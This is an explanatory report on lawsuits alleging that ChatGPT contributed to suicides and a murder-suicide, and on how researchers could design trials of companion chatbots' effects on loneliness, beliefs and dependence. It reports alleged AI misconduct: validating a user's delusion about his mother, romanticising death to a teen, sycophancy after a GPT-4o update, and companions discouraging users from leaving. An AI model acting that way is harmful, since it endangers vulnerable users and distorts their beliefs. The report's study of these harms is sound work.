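The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. Publishing the list was not an admission that ChatGPT caused his death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists four more wrongful-death claims, over the deaths of people aged 17 to 48.

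In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate is suing in a California state court, and the family has brought a separate suit. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop the family's suit, but letting a suit go ahead does not establish that its claims are true.

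One of the most recent cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts.

In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated, including those over Raine and Adams, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter rules for defective products. The families say ChatGPT is a product with a defective design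 because it put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. OpenAI has acknowledged that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, but that acknowledgement is about the model in general, not its part in any death.

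These lawsuits may still produce useful evidence. A complaint quotes the passages that best support the family's case, whereas a trial could bring out whole chat histories, medical records and testimony about the person's life. But a verdict would only settle who was legally responsible for one death, and wouldn't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

### Triggering, worsening or coincidence

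A chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. The three previously healthy Vanderbilt patients and the woman who tried to resurrect her sibling are possible examples. But psychosis often develops over months, and early signs such as suspicion or withdrawal are easy to miss, so some of these people may have been falling ill before they began confiding in a chatbot.

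The evidence that chatbots worsen an existing illness is stronger. It includes most of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, several case reports, and chat logs in which the chatbot endorsed a delusion. There is also a plausible mechanism, since a chatbot that agrees with everything doesn't raise the doubts that a friend might. Østergaard thinks the evidence is strong enough to urge caution in anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is reasonable advice for people at high risk, even though his study could not show what would have happened to the patients without a chatbot.

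Coincidence must explain some of the cases, because many of the people who fall ill each year already use a chatbot. Illness can also cause heavy use. Suppose Tom, the invented user from earlier, is becoming manic. He sleeps three hours a night and wants to discuss grand ideas at four in the morning, when only the chatbot is available. His log would show weeks of growing use before a hospital stay, just as it would if the chatbot had made him ill.

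The timing of cases is weak evidence that sycophancy contributed to the harm. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, harm began mostly between April and September 2025, soon after the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly, and the Human Line Project opened its reporting form in August 2025, when people were most likely to report recent harm.

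A case–control study could distinguish these explanations much better. Researchers would recruit cases, who have had a first psychotic episode, and controls, who are similar but have not, and compare both groups' chat records from before the cases' first symptoms. Suppose that 60 of 200 cases had used a chatbot for more than an hour a day, compared with 60 of 400 controls. The odds of such heavy use would be 60 to 140 among the cases and 60 to 340 among the controls, an odds ratio of about 2.4.

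If the overlap between chatbot use and psychosis were coincidence, the odds ratio would be close to 1. If illness were driving people to chatbots, heavy use would be more common among cases than controls only after the cases' symptoms began. If chatbots triggered psychosis, heavy use would be more common among cases before their symptoms began, even among people with no earlier signs of illness. To test whether chatbots worsen existing illness, researchers would compare people with a diagnosis who relapsed with similar people who didn't.

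Dating the first symptoms would be the hardest part, since patients and families often recognise them only in hindsight. Researchers would also need complete chat records from both groups, and people who have become paranoid about an AI company may not want to share theirs.

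## Designing a study that could confirm or refute harm

No study appears to have randomly assigned people who want a companion chatbot, followed them for a year and tracked both their beliefs and their feelings. The table compares experiments on belief with field studies of existing users. Its last column lists a design choice that would close each gap.

| | Belief experiments | Field studies | Design choice |
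|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly paid strangers | People who chose a companion | Recruit companion users and people about to become users |
| Length | Usually minutes | Months or years of use | Follow everyone for at least a year |
| Product | A chatbot set up by researchers | Replika, Character.AI and similar apps | Use real companion apps |
| Topic | Usually assigned | Chosen by the user | Track beliefs that users name themselves |
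| Outcome | Agreement with a statement | Loneliness, dependence, wellbeing | Measure all of these in the same people |
| Comparison | Groups formed at random | Users and non-users who already differed | Randomise when or how people use a companion |

Some trials already close one or two of these gaps. Researchers in the month-long British trial measured both attachment and some beliefs, but they chose the chatbot and the topics and recruited from the general public rather than among people looking for a companion.

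### What to randomise

Researchers can randomise when a person starts using a companion chatbot, whether they take a break from it, and how it behaves, although they can't assign anyone to form a friendship with it.

| Random assignment to | Participants | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early or late start | People about to try a companion | What does starting do? | Many people soon stop |
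| A four-week or one-day pause | Established users | What does going without do? | The loss itself may upset people |
| An agreeable or more candid version | Anyone using the app | What does agreement do? | Nobody goes without a chatbot |

For the first comparison, researchers would recruit people who plan to try an AI companion. A random half would get a free one-year companion subscription and help setting it up. The others would get an audiobook subscription of the same value, and the companion subscription a year later. This is an encouragement design, in which people can ignore the offer. The result would apply to people who want a companion, whereas the French trial included people who had never used AI.

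The main difficulty is keeping the two groups' chatbot use different for a year. Few people in the Replika trial by Guingrich and Graziano kept using the app after it ended. People who seek out a companion would probably keep using it longer, but some of those asked to wait would start early.

Researchers can test how a companion is affecting people who have had one for months by asking them to stop using it temporarily. Zhao and colleagues, who had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants, argue that such experiments will become more necessary as fewer people remain who have never used AI.

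The third comparison would vary how readily the companion agrees with the user, while keeping both versions equally warm. The more candid version would point out when the user had given only one side of a quarrel and ask how the other person might describe it. Agreement is a good feature to vary because it could affect both beliefs and dependence. Either a company would have to build the two versions, or researchers would have to run their own app, and few people who already use a companion would want to switch to it.

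### Lessons from people paid to stop

Economists developed the method for the pause by paying people to give up social media. Zhao and colleagues cite studies led by Hunt Allcott in which people who stopped could socialise more offline and feel better. Following Allcott's team, they also had the control group give up AI for one day. Everyone therefore signed up for the same kind of task, which makes it harder for participants to guess what result the researchers expect.

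Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in their ChatGPT accounts, so it could detect messages sent from a phone. Of those who finished, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. The extension couldn't detect the use of other chatbots on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report it. A study of companion chatbots, which people often use on phones, would need to block and record use there too.

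People in the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. The extra money might itself have improved their mood, and it may also explain why only 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Researchers could reduce both problems by giving the control group an equally well-paid task, such as keeping a daily record of meals.

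Participants also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week. The most dependent companion users would probably refuse, so the study would miss the most important group. Researchers could instead ask each person how much they would want for a four-week pause, and pay that amount up to a limit. The amounts would also be a useful measure of dependence. People who asked for more than the limit could still answer the surveys, which would show how they differed from those who took part.

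A companion pause would need to last longer than two weeks, because users may grieve at first. If Dana, our invented user, felt worse on day three but better than usual on day 28, a short study would wrongly conclude that the pause had harmed her. Researchers should also follow up with participants after the pause. Zhao and colleagues surveyed people two weeks after they could use AI again, and found loneliness 0.16 SD lower in the group that had paused for two weeks than in the control group. The app would have to preserve Dana's companion and its memories during the pause, so that she didn't fear losing it for good.

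The benefit was larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. A study of companion chatbots should therefore recruit users with a wide range of experience and randomise newer and longer-term users separately, as Zhao and colleagues did.

### Measuring beliefs and dependence in the same people

The beliefs most at risk are probably about private matters, such as whether a partner is faithful, and researchers usually can't tell whether those beliefs are true. They could ask participants for predictions instead. At the start, a participant might write that her oldest friend is avoiding her. Each month she would rate how sure she was of this and predict something she could later check, such as whether the friend would accept her next invitation.

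A simple way to score a prediction is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Dana gives a 30% chance that her friend will accept her invitation, and the friend does, her score is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If she had said 80%, it would have been 0.04. If an agreeable companion distorts beliefs, its users should make worse predictions than users of the candid version. The method is imperfect because Dana could make her prediction come true by being cold to her friend, or she could never send the invitation.

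A separate test could show whether a bond makes a chatbot more persuasive. After six months, all participants would hear the same argument on a harmless subject, such as whether a city should replace its buses with trams. A random half would hear it from their own companion, and the rest would hear it in the same words from an unfamiliar character running on the same model. If the companion changed minds more, the researchers could attribute the difference to familiarity or the bond rather than the argument. They could then check whether the difference was largest among the most dependent users, but this would only show a correlation, since nobody can randomise dependence directly.

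Every month, participants would also report their loneliness before a chat, their wellbeing, and how often they had met friends or eaten alone. The dependence questions should measure closeness to the chatbot separately from loss of control. A friend or relative could report independently on how often they saw the participant, because participants who know which group they are in may bias their answers.

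Researchers should record when and for how long people use the companion, but make sharing the conversations optional. In the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues, 326 of 442 people (74%) shared records of how much they had used ChatGPT. In the first Character.AI survey, only 21% donated any chats. The two groups differed in other ways, but a study that required full transcripts would probably lose many of its most attached users.

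### How many people the study needs

For a study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, meaning that the 95% interval excludes zero, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). A standard error measures how much an estimate varies by chance. For the difference between two groups of *n* people, it is √(2/*n*) standard deviations (SD). Each group therefore needs about 15.7 divided by the square of the true effect in SD.

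| True effect, in SD | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 170 |
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |
| 0.06 | 4,400 |

The number for the comparison of early and late starters then depends on how many people take up the offer, how stable loneliness is, and how many drop out:

1. Suppose a companion raises loneliness by 0.10 SD among people who use it, and the offer raises the share who use one by 60 percentage points. The average effect of the offer is 0.06 SD, so the study needs 4,400 people per group.
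2. Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes variation that has nothing to do with the chatbot. If scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.7, the study needs only 51% as many people (1 − 0.7²), or about 2,240.
3. If 30% drop out over the year, researchers have to recruit about 3,200 per group (2,240 ÷ 0.7), or 6,400 in all.

That sample is smaller than the French trial's, though people about to try a companion are harder to find than members of an online panel. If the offer raised use by only 30 percentage points, the study would need four times as many people. If only 37% returned after a year, as in *Living with AI Companions*, it would need about 6,100 per group.

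Even a study of 6,400 people could settle the dispute over isolated users only if companions affect isolated and well-connected people very differently. Estimates of how an effect differs between two halves of a sample are much less precise than estimates of the overall effect. If half the participants were isolated and half were well connected, the study could reliably detect a difference in effect of 0.20 SD. That would be enough if companions made isolated people 0.10 SD lonelier and well-connected people 0.10 SD less lonely, but not if the effects were half that size.

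Detecting an effect on rare outcomes would require impractically large groups. Suppose 0.10% of people have a psychiatric crisis in a year without a companion, and 0.15% have one with it. Detecting that difference would take 7.85 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0015 × 0.9985) ÷ 0.0005², or about 78,000 people per group. In groups that large, researchers would expect about 78 crises without the companion and 117 with it. In groups of 3,200, they would expect about three and five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing people who have had a crisis with similar people who haven't is a more practical way to study such outcomes.

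### Telling a negligible effect from an undetected one

The Replika trial could have missed a harm large enough to matter. De Freitas summarises it as finding "no overall effect" on loneliness, but its groups were so small that the 95% interval would extend about 0.3 SD on either side of the estimate, before any adjustment for starting scores.

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers first choose the smallest harm worth caring about, or margin. In a non-inferiority test, they assume that the harm is at least that large and reject this assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies below the margin. An equivalence test sets a margin in both directions, so researchers can also check whether any benefit is negligible.

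A reasonable margin for loneliness might be 0.10 SD. If the SD is 2 points on the three-question scale, this is 0.2 points, equivalent to one person in five moving one answer one step towards "often". The next table shows how researchers would interpret four possible results. The intervals are about as wide as those the 6,400-person study would produce for people who changed their use because of the offer.

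| Increase in loneliness, in SD | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.27 | Harm large enough to matter |
| 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 | Harm, but perhaps too small to matter |
| 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.12 | Undecided |
| 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.08 | No harm large enough to matter |

Many researchers would report both of the last two results as "no significant effect", although only the last is evidence against a meaningful harm. The British trial estimated the effect of warmth on emotional health at 0.00 SD, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which would also count as evidence against a meaningful harm.

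A study needs 1,570 people per group to detect a harm of 0.10 SD, and the same number to rule one out if the true effect is zero. If companions raise loneliness by 0.04 SD, the true effect is only 0.06 SD below the harm being ruled out, so the study needs 4,400 per group. Neither figure allows for uptake or dropout.

Researchers must publish the margin before the data come in, or they could choose one that suits the result. Fréget and colleagues registered opposing predictions for the French trial but set no margin for a negligible effect. The pause by Zhao and colleagues shows why a margin matters. They planned to detect effects of 0.3 SD, but loneliness fell by 0.10 SD during the pause. Their figures imply an interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, which includes both trivial and clearly worthwhile effects.

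The study's registration should set a margin for each alleged harm, meaning the smallest change that would count as harmful. For human contact, it might be one fewer meeting a month with friends or relatives. Failed attempts to cut down on chatbot use should count as harm, but feeling close to the chatbot should not by itself. For personal beliefs, harm would mean that the user's predictions become less accurate. A changed opinion would not be enough, since a companion might persuade someone of something true.

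With four main outcomes, a simple correction for the number of tests raises the number of recruits needed by about 42%, to roughly 4,500 per group. Researchers could then report each outcome separately, for example that a companion increased dependence but not loneliness.

### Models that change during the study

A company will probably update its companion chatbot at least once during a year-long study. Researchers could avoid this by running a fixed model themselves, but they would get precise results about a product that few people still used. Letting the model change is more realistic, and researchers could track the changes by sending it the same 200 messages every week and measuring how warmly it replied and how often it agreed.

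Recruiting people in monthly batches would help separate the effects of long use from those of app updates and outside events. If loneliness rose in each batch's sixth month, long use would more likely be the cause, whereas if it rose in every batch in the same week, an update or outside event would be. The company would also have to maintain the difference between the agreeable and candid versions through every update so that the study could compare them.

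### Access to company data

Companies hold the best records of what people say to companion chatbots and how long they talk to them. Some researchers have agreements to use these records, but the Center for Humane Technology, an American advocacy group, says in *Missing Data AI* that these agreements are one-off and time-limited, and usually require a contact inside the company. Researchers also have to trust that the data are complete, and may hesitate to publish unflattering results if they want access again. The group has an interest in the subject because it advised the legal team of Adam Raine's family, but these are weaknesses in any study that depends on a company's goodwill.

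The group points to two models from medicine. UK Biobank follows half a million people who agreed to share health data with approved researchers. In Sentinel, the American system for monitoring drug safety, hospitals and insurers keep their records and return only the answers to researchers' questions.

A study of companion chatbots could combine the two. With participants' consent, the company would answer questions such as how many minutes each person chatted per week. Researchers could check the answers against records that a random sample of participants had downloaded. Without a company's help, researchers would have to rely on donated chats and tracking software, and probably couldn't vary the product.

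Simulated users cannot replace human participants in a study of harm. Many evaluations have one AI play the user and another reply, which is useful for testing whether a companion tries to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. But a simulated user has no friends, so these tests cannot show whether companions lead people to neglect theirs. Researchers would also need real conversations to check whether the simulated user behaves like a person.

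### Consent, safety and minors

Giving people a product that might harm them is easier to justify if they were about to get it anyway. In the early-start group, researchers would mostly pay for an app that participants had already chosen or let them start using it sooner. Researchers would still need to warn participants about emotional dependence, even though the warning might change how they used the app.

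The pause carries a different risk because some Replika users credit the app with stopping a suicide attempt. Researchers should therefore not ask anyone who relies on a companion in a crisis to give it up. Everyone else should be able to end the pause at any time and reach a human counsellor. An independent committee could compare severe events between the groups during the study and stop it early if one group was clearly worse off.

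Researchers who collect conversations also have a duty to flag messages about suicide quickly and have staff ready to respond. If a participant told her companion chatbot that she was thinking of killing herself, and researchers stored the message and read it six months later, they would have failed her. Recording only the length of conversations would protect her privacy better, but the researchers wouldn't know that she was in danger.

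Results from adults may not apply to teenagers. Asking teenagers to start using a companion would be hard to defend, so researchers would probably have to limit themselves to asking them to pause or delay use, and to brief supervised experiments. In written answers to US senators, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein (2025) suggested having adolescents work through a disagreement with either a person or an agreeable chatbot, then measuring how well they solved problems and managed their emotions. That experiment would safely test one mechanism, but it wouldn't measure the effect of using a companion for a year.

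Requiring parental consent protects children but can make their chatbot use harder to study. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 children in American middle schools and found that they used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers." These children might refuse to take part or hide what they did if researchers had to tell their parents about it. Parents could consent to the study without seeing their child's answers, provided everyone knew in advance which dangers the researchers would report.

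### Studies under way

The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a randomised trial, planned for 2026, that follows people for several months. It is meant to test whether people who get used to a knowledgeable, agreeable AI come to value other people less, and whether this affects how much they help or harm others. The trial should provide some of the first experimental evidence on the claim that users start to expect chatbot-like agreement from people. Because the project covers many kinds of AI use, it may say less about devoted users of companion chatbots.

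The main experiment planned with children concerns smartphones. In January 2026, the Huo Family Foundation (2026) announced funding for ONSET Mobile, a British project that will follow more than 40,000 children and cover both social media and AI use. Its researchers will also recruit about 800 children, randomly assign half to wait about six months longer for a first smartphone, and track both groups for two years. With 400 children per group, they could detect effects of about 0.20 SD before allowing for dropout. But a phone also gives children access to games, social media and messages from friends, so the researchers couldn't attribute a difference between the groups to chatbots alone.

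Other projects collect accounts from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. SPIRALS, at Stanford, asks for their stories and, optionally, their transcripts. Such accounts could reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but they can't show how common those harms are.

The AI Psychological Research Coalition, founded by Zak Stein, is trying to coordinate work of this kind. Its backers include Prinstein, his university and the Center for Humane Technology. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced in February that it was joining the coalition, then called the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. The coalition also collects anonymous accounts of changes in mood, behaviour or relationships after long use of AI, but only from adults.

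The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Psychologists and civil society leaders attended, according to the coalition's announcement, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that lawyers and parents also attended.

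According to SmarterArticles, participants agreed on seven research areas, including social relationships, overreliance, mental illness, child development, and "epistemology and information", which covers what people believe and how they come to believe it. The agenda includes beliefs and dependence, but as separate areas. The group also plans shared research infrastructure and a continually updated literature review, either of which could make a large joint trial easier to run.

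Several of the coalition's backers campaign for stricter rules on AI, and a Fairplay lawyer said in the February announcement that chatbots and AI toys had "already caused serious harm". This doesn't make the coalition's research wrong, but it gives sceptics an easy reason to dismiss any harm the research finds. A trial would be harder to dismiss if researchers who doubt the harm helped choose the margins and signed the registration before the trial began.
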